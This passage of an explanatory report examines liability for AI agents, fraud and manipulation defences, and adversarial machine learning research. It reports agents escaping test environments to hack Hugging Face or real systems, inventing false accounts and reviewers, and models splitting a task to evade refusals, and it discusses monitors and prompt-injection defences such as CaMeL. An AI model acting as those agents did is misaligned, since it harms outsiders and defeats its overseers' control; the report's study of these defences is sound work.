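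| Evaluator | Usually not to blame | To blame if it hid or carelessly missed the problem | Not to blame if its tests were sound |
| Tool provider (the hosting site) | To blame only if it ignored warnings about the accounts | The same | Not to blame |

The foreseeable variant is the hardest to judge because several parties could have prevented the damage. The company applied the pressure, and the developer sold a model with a known fault. The evaluator did its job by reporting that fault, which leaves the company with a much weaker excuse than if the result had stayed private.

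In the unforeseeable variant, somebody lost $50,000 even though everyone took reasonable care. The law therefore needs a principle other than blame for deciding who bears that loss.

The real British incident does not fit the table neatly, because AISI was both the operator and the evaluator. It also had a legitimate reason to remove safeguards, since an evaluator that tests a model only with strong safeguards in place may never learn what the model can do without them.

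Publishing an incident can also move the next one from unforeseeable to foreseeable. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding when it is careless to omit a precaution:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting internet access for 122 test runs costs $5,000 and that a successful attack on an outsider would cost $1 million. A laboratory that puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 100,000 per run expects a loss of $1,220, so it can defend leaving access open. If it reads AISI's report and raises its estimate to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $122,000, so leaving access open is careless.

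### Who should pay

Under a negligence rule, people pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. This gives operators a reason to take precautions and spares those who take them. Critics object that victims bear the cost of every unforeseeable act. Victims also have to prove carelessness with records that the defendant usually holds. The maintainer of myNetwork could not have shown what instructions the agent had received if AISI had kept quiet.

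A stricter rule would make operators pay for any harm their agents do, however careful they were. The argument for it is that operators choose to run the agents and benefit from them, and a victim would not have to prove what the operator knew. Operators would also have a reason to consider whether a task needs an agent at all. But someone running an agent at home may be unable to pay, and cannot inspect or retrain a commercial model. Compulsory insurance would help operators pay, but it would not help a victim who, like Shambaugh at first, does not know who the operator is.

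Others would put more of the cost on the developer, who can correct a model's behaviour for every customer at once and usually has more money. The main objection is that developers do not control how others use their models. AISI's agents ran without the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI normally apply, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it. If developers had to pay for everything those users did, they might stop releasing open models. Dividing the cost according to how much control each party had would be fairer, but each would have a reason to blame the others, and a victim might face years of litigation.

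Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The law removes the advantage of claiming that an agent acted alone, at least in civil cases, but the person suing still has to prove the rest of the claim.

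A lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far the law holds a company responsible for what its AI agents do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

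The group accuses OpenAI of accessing the systems "knowingly and without permission", so it would not win just because a court rejected the autonomy defence. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. No one alleges that OpenAI ordered the attack. A court may therefore have to decide whether knowing that agents are likely to break the rules is close enough to knowing about this break-in.

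### What agent identifiers would have settled

An agent identifier is a credential attached to an agent's accounts or messages that links them to the agent's operator. It could work like a car's number plate, which everyone can see but only a registry can match to an owner.

If both invented users on GitHub had carried identifiers, Demir could have seen that the same operator ran them, and the second opinion would no longer have been persuasive. In Philadelphia, the police could have used an identifier to learn whom to contact, but only if somebody had looked in the spam folder. In the matplotlib case, an identifier would have made it possible to find the operator without appealing for a confession, but it would not have shown whether the operator ordered the post.

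An identifier for the operator can also be too coarse. In the British test, several agents used the same accounts, so AISI would have needed a separate identifier for each run to tell which agent had posted a message. Those identifiers would still not show how to divide responsibility between an agent that leaves instructions and another that follows them.

The larger difficulty is that an agent can omit its identifier and open an account as a person, as Mythos 5 did. To prevent this, a site would have to check that every new account belongs to a registered agent or a real human. Honest people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, would lose some privacy. If only some sites made the check, a missing identifier on other sites would be little evidence of whether a person or an agent had opened the account.

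### What tamper-evident logs would have settled

A log records what an agent received, wrote and did. In a tamper-evident log, software gives each entry a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

The hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one, so altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The log's owner could still rewrite the whole chain, so the software has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an outsider. That outsider can then detect changes to earlier entries, but cannot tell whether the owner left something out before the software recorded it.

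In the matplotlib case, such a log could have shown whether anyone told the agent to attack Shambaugh, which was the main question. It would have been convincing only if the operator had sent the fingerprints elsewhere before the dispute began. An operator who planned the attack could also have turned logging off.

AISI's logs were good enough to trace the accounts. Tamper-evident logs would make its findings easier for outsiders to trust, since AISI was investigating its own test. AISI intends to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. But even with a perfect copy of the agent's written reasoning, METR might not be able to tell whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person. The reasoning contains evidence for both interpretations, and what a model writes before acting does not always accurately explain why it acts. METR also could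 not determine from logs alone how much risk AISI should have accepted.

In Philadelphia, the transcript existed from the first day, but the delay arose because nobody had examined it. Such records are hard to search at the scale AI companies work at. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The scan found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access.

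Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other break-in of similar or greater severity. Anthropic found the milder police tip about three weeks after publishing the results.

A log is much easier to use once someone knows where to look. AISI's transcripts had contained the false identities for up to three days before the unusual traffic prompted staff to read them.

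## Protecting people when detection and attribution fail

A rule such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details can stop a fraud that nobody has noticed, whoever wrote the fraudulent email. Such rules protect payments, passwords and code quite well. They do much less to protect opinions, because people can change their minds without taking any step that a bank or an employer could check.

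### Guarding the action

The argument for such rules has three premises:

1. A well-made message may look exactly like an honest one to the person who receives it.
2. The message often does no harm until the target acts on it by paying, disclosing a secret or approving code.
3. An organisation can guard that action with a check that applies whoever asks for it.

If all three hold, defenders should protect the action and not only the inbox.

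Recent experiments support the first premise. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated personalised phishing emails written by AI as more realistic than ordinary phishing samples (4.17 against 3.77 on average) and less suspicious. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue that harmful coordination among AI agents can look harmless even to someone who sees every message.

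People still notice what a message asks for. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found that participants often distrusted requests to check a password or send a document even when the message looked professional. A fraudster can improve the wording but can't leave out the request, so defences are better aimed at the request than at the wording.

The same reasoning applies when the target is an AI agent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want designers to borrow two practices from computer security: blocking anything that isn't explicitly allowed, and giving each program only the access it needs. An agent that reads invoices doesn't need to be able to add payees. Without that ability, the worst a manipulated agent can do with a false invoice is pass it to a person.

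### Confirming, approving and delaying

Suppose a clerk gets an email, apparently from a supplier, with a new account number. To confirm it over a second channel, she finds the supplier's phone number in a record made before the email arrived, calls it, and asks the person who answers to read out the new account number. If she used a phone number from the email, she might be calling the fraudster. A cloned voice doesn't help him if he doesn't answer the call. He can still succeed if he has already changed the supplier's phone number in the company's records, so changes to contact details need the same check.

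Intel 471's *How you can defend against AI-driven fraud and phishing* (2025) recommends confirming payments and password resets through a second channel, but the security company gives no figures for how much fraud this stops. The method also works only when there is an honest party to call. A real bank can tell a customer that it never asked her to move her savings, but someone who phones a fake investment company reaches the criminals. In the UK, losses to criminals posing as banks, police or other organisations fell by 12% in 2025, while losses to investment fraud rose by 40%, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it, because victims of investment fraud often report it more than a year later.

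With two-person approval, one employee prepares a payment and another releases it. If each misses one fraud in five and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 25. If the second trusts the first without checking, they will still miss one in five. The second person should therefore compare the request with something the sender didn't supply, such as the signed contract. The organisation also has to decide in advance who may approve, because an attacker can invent a second reviewer, as the agent that attacked myNetwork did in the British test.

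Payment delays matter because stolen money moves quickly. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK payments regulator, examined authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals deceive account holders into sending the money themselves. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund. Holding a payment gives staff time to phone the customer and help them reconsider, which some staff call "breaking the spell". One firm introduced holds along with better monitoring and clearer warnings, and its losses were about 50% below its own forecast, but there is no way to tell how much of that difference came from the holds.

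Payment limits cap the damage from one mistake, but Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters now ask victims for several smaller payments. A limit on the total sent to a new payee over a week would therefore work better than a limit on each payment. Neither limits nor a 24-hour delay would do much for the widower whose false friend in Leeds spent six weeks winning his trust, because he would still believe her after the delay.

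### Logins that cannot be talked out of people

A caller can persuade someone to read out a password or a code from a text message. Phishing-resistant login removes that possibility by using a secret that the user never sees. IBM's *What is phishing resistant MFA and how does it work?* describes keys that work only with the legitimate website. The usual process is:

1. When the user registers, her device creates two matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public one.
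2. At each login, the website sends the device a new random number.
3. The browser tells the device the address of the site she is actually visiting.
4. The device signs the number only if it has a key for that address, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key for it, even if the user is completely deceived.

Companies report striking results with security keys, though most of the evidence comes from firms with an interest in the technology. WorkOS, which sells login software, cites Google's report of no successful phishing among its more than 85,000 employees after it began requiring the keys in early 2017. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, points to similar attacks on two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Only Cloudflare, where all employees used security keys, prevented a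 full attack, even though three of them had typed their passwords into the fake page.

Microsoft says that phishing-resistant login can block over 99% of attacks on user accounts, according to Swif, a software vendor. This well-known figure is less relevant to manipulation because 97% of the attacks Microsoft sees consist of trying common passwords on many accounts, which doesn't involve deceiving anyone.

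These logins are still uncommon, although Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025) found that adoption among its business customers rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year. Attackers can get around them by targeting account recovery, for example by telling a help desk that they have lost their phone (Security Boulevard, 2026). A help desk therefore needs to verify such requests through a second channel before it resets a login. Many people also copy their keys between devices through an Apple or Google account, and anyone who takes over that account can get the keys. No login method can stop a customer from sending her savings to a fraudster after she has logged in herself.

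### What staff training achieves

Many organisations rely on training instead. They send staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this kind of training on more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. Over eight months, employees received simulated emails based on ten stories. The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

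Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8% to 12.1%. The email's topic mattered much more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Staff who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to fail, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several sessions of plain text did worse.

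Other studies found similar results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people who received optional training after a click later clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in an untrained group of about the same size. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. Those who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Lasting differences between people explained most of that gap, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the advice page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because the earlier click had caused no harm.

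*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging. It reports that continuous simulated attacks with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. The rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, when many employees were on holiday, then settled at about 4.2%. Such trends need an untrained comparison group, because Ho and colleagues' results show that changing the story used in a simulated attack can alter the click rate far more than training does.

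Even a real improvement of 1.7 points offers little protection when a single click is enough for an attack to succeed. If an attacker writes to 50 employees who act independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Reporting is a more promising goal, because here too one person can be enough. Only 5.6% of the university staff reported a typical simulated email. Yet if 50 people received it and acted independently, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. The security team could then delete the message from every inbox, provided the report arrived before the damage was done. Hydari and colleagues found that an advice page urging people to report suspicious messages could largely remove the tendency to click again. *Engineered Persuasion* also recommends teaching staff to verify and report, and to remember that personal details don't prove a message is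 genuine.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that one payment request in 10,000 is fraudulent and that each fraud costs $50,000. A check costs $2 and stops 80% of frauds. The average saving per request, after paying for the check, is

p × s × L − c

where p is the share of requests that are fraudulent, s the share of frauds the check stops, L the loss from each fraud and c the cost of the check. Here the check prevents $4 of losses per request, which leaves $2 after its cost. The table changes one figure at a time.

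| Change | Loss prevented per request | Net saving per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| One request in 1,000 is fraudulent | $40.00 | $38.00 |
| One request in 20,000 is fraudulent | $2.00 | $0 |
| Each fraud costs $5,000 | $0.40 | −$1.60 |
| The check stops 30% of frauds | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| The check costs $10 | $4.00 | −$6.00 |

A company can easily underestimate the cost of checking orders. If one check in 100 holds up an honest order and loses the company $300, that adds an average of $3 to the cost of each check. This brings the total to $5 per check, and checking every order then costs more than it saves.

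Checking only some requests can solve this. In the earlier example of the accounts office, 10% of honest requests and 80% of fraudulent ones were urgent, including 1% of honest requests and 50% of fraudulent ones that were urgent and also gave new bank details. For a million requests, at $2 a check, the results would be:

| What the company checks | Number of checks | Cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
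|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000,000 | $2.00 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Every urgent request | 100,070 | $0.20 million | $3.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Urgent requests with new bank details | 10,049 | $0.02 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

Checking the routine requests as well would cost about $1.8 million and prevent only $0.8 million of losses. But fraudsters can easily stop sounding urgent, and a company that checked only urgent requests would then miss the fraud. It is much harder for them to avoid giving a new account number, because they need somewhere to receive the money, so checking every new account number may keep working even after fraudsters learn about it.

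Most payments are too small to justify a manual check. Frontier Economics estimates that UK customers lost £116 to authorised push payment fraud for every £1 million they sent through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers. If all payments were equally risky, the expected loss on a £1,000 payment would be about 12p, and a check that stopped 80% of fraud would save about 9p. Banks therefore still use detection software to choose which payments to hold. If it flags an honest customer's payment by mistake, she gets a phone call but keeps her account.

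### When the target is a belief

The main objection to guarding actions is that political manipulation may succeed without the victim taking any action. Someone who reads posts from invented citizens for a month may come to distrust an election, and a bank or employer can't prevent that by requiring a second signature. She may later vote differently, but a democracy can't hold her ballot for 24 hours while officials check who influenced her.

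Some influence operations depend on a step that somebody can guard. The people behind "Ervin B. Hoskins", the invented journalist, needed an editor to accept his column, and the editor could have asked him for a video call. Election officials can tell voters in advance that they never change a polling date by phone. But most online persuasion reaches readers directly, with no such step to guard. The remaining defences make false crowds smaller, more expensive or less convincing.

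One protection is to limit how fast any message can spread. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already passed through a long chain of forwards. The company said the number of such messages fell by 70%. WhatsApp can apply the rule even though encryption prevents it from reading the messages. But the figure doesn't show whether people believed fewer false claims, and the rule slowed true messages too.

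Platforms can apply similar limits to new accounts. If each new account can reach only 50 strangers a day, an operator with 1,000 of them can still reach 50,000. Operators can also wait or buy older accounts, as IntelEye did. The limit would also restrict striking nurses who joined that week to explain their case. Such a limit is most useful for gaining time to investigate.

Model providers can sometimes stop a campaign before it starts, but a banned customer can return under another name or switch to an open-weight model, like those used for the Iranian and Chinese agents. Disruption therefore most hinders operators who depend on the best commercial models.

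Warning people in advance doesn't require finding the operator. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos explaining common manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and false choices. They ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube and tested about 22,600 users. Within a day of seeing a video, users were about 5% better at recognising a technique than those who hadn't seen one. The effect is small, but a video can reach millions of people cheaply.

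However, people who can recognise a manipulation technique may still misjudge whether a claim is true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games designed to teach people about fake news and found that players became more suspicious of both true and false news, without getting better at telling them apart. That could do more harm than good where most news is true. A general warning that "anyone online may be a bot" could have the same effect, and would also help a politician who wanted to dismiss real critics as bots.

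### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A false crowd would cost more if each account needed a different human being. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to prove this without revealing anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. It then certifies a secret number stored on her phone, without learning the number. When she joins a website, the phone could compute

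pseudonym = H(secret number, name of the website)

where H is a hash function like the one used for tamper-evident logs. The phone also proves mathematically that the secret is certified. If she tries to open a second account on the same site, the pseudonym will be the same, so the site can refuse. Another site gets a different pseudonym, so the two can't match their records.

A credential shows that an account belongs to a real person, but not that she writes the posts or means them. If people will rent out their credentials for $20 each, 1,000 false citizens would cost $20,000. That price may deter the man in Bangladesh who ran 29 Claude accounts, but not a government, which might also issue credentials to people who don't exist. The dating network shows that operators can find real people to do the tasks that need a human.

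The privacy risks depend heavily on the design. If the issuer kept a copy of the secret, it could calculate a dissident's pseudonym on every site. A simpler system that collects names would be worse. South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting, until its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012 for violating freedom of expression. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean services. Even a well-designed credential excludes people who can't prove their identity to an issuer, such as some refugees, and people who are afraid to try.

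The drawbacks of requiring credentials are easier to justify where the number of people matters. A petition, a public consultation or a list of trending topics is misleading if one operator can count as 1,000 citizens. The value of a whistleblower's report of a chemical leak doesn't depend on a head count, so a platform gains much less by requiring a credential from her. A site could let anyone post but count only verified people in its totals.

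Payment checks also intrude on people, but more narrowly than routine identity checks on speech, which would affect everyone who posts. To decide which transfers to hold, a bank profiles its customers' habits, and its staff may ask a customer why she is sending money to an unfamiliar recipient. However, banks already see payments, and staff ask only when money is about to leave the account.

### Why punishment is a weak main defence

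The earlier example of a $10,000 fraud and a $100,000 penalty assumed that every fraudster whom investigators caught would pay. Some operators are out of reach even when investigators know who they are, so the expected penalty is

a × e × F

where a is the chance that investigators identify the operator, e is the chance that a court or government can then enforce a penalty, and F is its size. If investigators identify one operator in ten and can enforce the $100,000 penalty against one in five of those, the expected penalty is only $2,000, and the fraud is still well worth attempting.

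Deterring that fraud through severity alone would require a $500,000 penalty, which few fraudsters could pay. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in 2013 and concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Agents make deterrence harder because they can work from a country that won't extradite their operator.

Mistakes weaken deterrence further. What matters to a potential offender is how much the risk of punishment rises if he offends. If q is his chance of punishment when guilty and w his chance when innocent, the deterrent is worth

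(q − w) × F

Suppose a hacking group's reputation is so bad that it faces a 4% chance of punishment for other people's attacks and a 10% chance for its own. If the penalty is $100,000, attacking adds only $6,000 to the group's expected penalty, instead of the $10,000 it would add if the group were never punished for others' attacks. False flags worsen both probabilities because they help the guilty escape and lead investigators to the innocent. Raising the penalty would also increase the harm to anyone wrongly punished.

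Protecting the action makes deterrence easier. If checks stop 80% of attempts, a fraud that brought in $10,000 brings in $2,000 on average, so an expected penalty of $2,000 removes the profit. Prosecution is still worthwhile against people courts can reach, such as the owner of a local marketing firm, but it works best when the crime already brings in little.

### Duties on banks, carriers and platforms

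Regulators can locate an intermediary, such as a bank, and collect a fine from it, so a and e are both close to 1. A law can therefore give intermediaries a reason to prevent manipulation even when nobody ever finds the operator.

The UK has tried this with banks and other payment firms. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000, whether or not the firm was at fault. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank's share is especially important because that bank can refuse accounts to criminals and previously had little financial reason to look for them. In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), and firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness.

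Frontier Economics estimates that losses to this kind of fraud were about 21% lower in the new rule's first year than in 2023, or £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. But the five firms with the worst records for receiving stolen money cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%. This is consistent with the rule working, although unusually bad figures also tend to improve on their own.

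The rule cost the industry an estimated £44–56 million a year, excluding refunds, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. The net benefit would be smaller if the rule pushed some fraud into payments sent abroad, which it doesn't cover. Losses from those payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the true reduction in losses would be only £34 million, less than the cost. But fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the benefit would be larger than estimated.

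More recently, APP losses rose 22% year on year to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures include foreign payments and count cases when banks close them, so they include some older frauds. They show that refunds haven't solved the problem, but they don't refute Frontier Economics' estimate.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that platforms should have stronger duties, because refunds compensate victims without stopping the fraud. UK Finance's members pay those refunds, so they would benefit if platforms shared the cost. Still, 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, and each accounted for a third of the losses. A bank sees only the final payment, while the platform that sold the fake advertisement could have checked the advertiser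 weeks earlier.

Under rules in force in Singapore since December 2024, a bank that neglects specified duties, such as delaying risky activity on a newly activated account, must bear a customer's losses from certain phishing scams. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. These rules give companies a reason to take the listed precautions, but less reason than the British rule does to develop better ones.

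Phone carriers are also well placed to check caller identity, because every call enters the network through one of them. US carriers digitally sign many calls, rating how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown. Lingo Telecom, which had given the fake Biden calls the highest rating, agreed to pay $1 million. The regulator didn't have to show that the company knew about the cloned voice.

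Duties on intermediaries work best when the intermediary controls a necessary step, outsiders can count its failures, and it loses something when it blocks honest people. Banks meet these conditions fairly well, since customers will leave a bank that keeps blocking their rent payments. Platforms can meet them for advertisers and online sellers, who are paying customers and can reasonably be asked for identification.

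Political posts are different because a platform that is fined for every fake account it misses, but not for closing a real person's account, will close too many real accounts, especially if it is looking for quiet campaigns like those that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested. A law could instead require platforms to limit bulk account creation, publish their error rates for different communities, and give people a quick appeal to a human reviewer. Regulators can check whether platforms meet these requirements without deciding which opinions are genuine.

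## Research priorities in adversarial machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Most of its research concerns small changes to a model's input, which have little in common with manipulation such as a fraudster befriending a victim over six weeks. Franzmeyer et al., Hammond et al. and Schroeder de Witt et al. have each proposed research better suited to manipulation. Christian Schroeder de Witt co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is not independent.

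### The problem of small changes

In the field's standard problem, an attacker tries to make a model mislabel a photograph, such as one of a cat, that it had labeled correctly. The attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain that this was a good problem to study because the attacker's goal and limits were clear, anyone could count the wrong labels, and software could calculate which changes would do the most damage. Yet the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

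Limiting the size of an adversarial change makes sense for photographs, where the altered image can be compared with an original. A fraudulent email has no original, and the number of altered characters is a poor measure of the danger. Swapping an account number changes only a few digits but may cost a company $8,000, while every sentence of an honest reminder can be reworded without causing any loss.

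As Franzmeyer and colleagues point out, real attackers can also make large changes, for example by placing a printed patch in a camera's view. Success is also harder to define for manipulation than for mislabeling, since a wrong label is wrong whoever reads it, while a sentence like "the price goes up on Friday" is manipulative only if it is false.

### Limiting how detectable an attack is

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose limiting the statistical evidence that an attack leaves, as they did for illusory attacks. The attacker can then write anything that resembles what the victim would normally see. This limit matches the incentives of real attackers, who lose access when someone notices them.

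Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe attacks along eight dimensions, including detectability, attributability, how long the attack lasts and whether the damage is reversible. They argue that these dimensions compound, so an attack that is hard to detect, slow, irreversible and spread across many agents is much harder to stop than one that is only hard to detect.

Nobody can measure detectability outside a simulator, because doing so takes more clean data than real settings provide. A researcher who can generate a million clean runs of CartPole still has no way to collect a million honest emails from one supplier. Experiments on realistic messages therefore have to test against a particular detector, and evading one detector is much easier than being undetectable. The results are still useful if researchers state who is observing, what data that observer has and how many false alarms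 are acceptable.

Attackers can sometimes do more damage with a conspicuous attack than with a hidden one. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) compares attacks of different strengths on the traffic control of an intersection. The detector caught strong attacks sooner, but by the time it did, they had already delayed more vehicles than weak attacks did in total. A threat model limited to quiet attacks would have left out the most damaging ones.

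### Bounding the harm from undetected attacks

Even if some attacks are undetectable, designers can limit the harm they cause. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want explicit upper bounds on this harm, enforced through permissions, resources and the rules for how agents interact. They leave the formal theory to a later paper, but control engineers already have some of the tools. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017), for example, calculates bounds on how far an attacker can push a physical system without changing how often its detector raises an alarm.

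An invented example shows how such a bound could work for money. A company's purchasing agent spends a predictable average amount, with random daily variation that follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of $100. A manipulator gets the agent to overpay by d dollars a day. The average evidence per day is the KL divergence, d² / (2 × 100²), so the number of days until the evidence reaches about 100 to 1 is

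n = 2 × 100² × ln(100) / d² ≈ 92,000 / d²

| Overpayment per day | Days until the evidence is about 100 to 1 | Total lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9 | $900 |
| $50 | 37 | $1,800 |
| $16 | 360 | $5,800 |

Here, unlike at the intersection, the quiet attacker takes more, but only by waiting longer. Over T days, the most that a steady overpayment can take before the evidence reaches this level is

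100 × √(2 × T × ln(100))

which is about $5,800 for a year. The company can lower this bound without catching anyone. If it moved irregular purchases to a separate account and thereby halved the daily variation, the bound for the main account would also halve.

Acting on weaker evidence also lowers the bound, but it causes more false alarms. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) credits Urbina and colleagues with pointing out this trade-off. The increase in false alarms is sometimes small. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) proposes a new way to estimate a system's state from its sensor readings and reports simulations of 1,000 randomly drawn control systems. With that method, lowering the detector's alarm threshold to 75% of the level that rules out false alarms often caused no significant increase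 in them.

Bounds of this kind need a unit of harm, and there is no agreed unit for a changed opinion or a lost friendship. Protecting each company also doesn't necessarily protect the whole economy, since someone who manipulated 1,000 such purchasing agents could take $5.8 million in a year while staying within every company's bound. Permissions strict enough to give a low bound may also stop an agent from doing the work it was bought for.

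### Detectors for whole interactions

Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better detectors for agents that act over many steps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give an example of why checking single steps is not enough. An agent may have permission to read a file and to send a message, yet reading the file and then sending a message can leak its contents. They want monitoring software to check whether each action serves the agent's task and stays within its authority, as well as whether a message looks unusual.

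A detector of manipulation by AI agents needs testing against attackers who know about it and change their methods. Rando and colleagues note that the first evaluations of some language model defences overestimated how well they worked. One cause is using an AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the defence filters answers with a similar model, it removes the ones the judge would have counted as harmful. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even though both models may have missed the same harmful answers.

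Adaptive tests can also show whether evading a detector makes an attack less effective, in which case the detector can be useful even if it catches no one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, in which a trader places misleading orders to move a market price. As the researchers refined their detector, the spoofing strategy could adapt to evade it, but became less effective at misleading other traders.

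When adaptive testing finds no successful attack, one may still exist. With images, software found the worst attacks more reliably than people did, but Rando and colleagues say that human experts still do better with language models, which makes thorough tests slow and expensive. Monitors that judge whole conversations must also read more private material, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard this trade-off as unresolved.

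### Defences outside the model

Since better detectors may not be enough, Franzmeyer and colleagues also recommend defences in hardware and in the wider system. Calling a supplier before changing its bank details is a defence of this kind. For AI agents, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a design called CaMeL:

1. One AI model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a program.
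2. A second model reads emails and web pages from strangers, but cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

CaMeL is software that defends AI agents against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an agent reads. If a stranger's email gives a new delivery address for a confidential file, CaMeL can block the transfer, however persuasive the email is. In AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections, and agents using it completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it.

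Hardware can help in a narrower way. Some processors have a protected area of memory that an attacker cannot read even after taking over the rest of the computer. Storing an agent's keys and records there protects them from theft, but deceptive messages still reach the agent through its inbox.

CaMeL works less well when the plan depends on what a stranger's message contains, as when a user asks an agent to "do whatever the plumber's email says". More broadly, systems with many layers of defence have clearly protected users, but Rando and colleagues worry that outsiders cannot test them rigorously when companies keep the details secret. Adding layers could therefore make a company's system safer while making it harder for others to check that it is.

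### Tests with many agents, and with false flags

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon deal with one another. An experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, shows what such tests can miss. Claude 3 Opus could write complex code but refused harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards removed accepted them but was less capable. Working alone, each model produced the requested vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the harmless-looking parts of the task to Claude and the rest to Llama, the rate was 43%.

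Splitting a task this way also complicates attribution. One method is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose each model alone would have succeeded exactly 3% of the time, and the two together 43%. Each then adds 3 percentage points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, for an average of 21.5. The method measures contribution rather than blame, so it gives both models equal shares even though one did only work that looked innocent.

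Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that attribution methods assume honest participants, and that malicious agents may disguise their contributions. These methods therefore need tests that include false flags. Researchers could simulate operations with known operators, some of whom imitate another group's language, working hours and choice of servers. Investigators or software would then try to identify the operator.

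A single accuracy figure would hide the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose a method correctly attributes 90% of ordinary operations but blames the framed group in every false flag. If one operation in ten is a false flag, the method is still right 81% of the time overall. The test should therefore report results for false flags separately and allow "unknown" as an answer.

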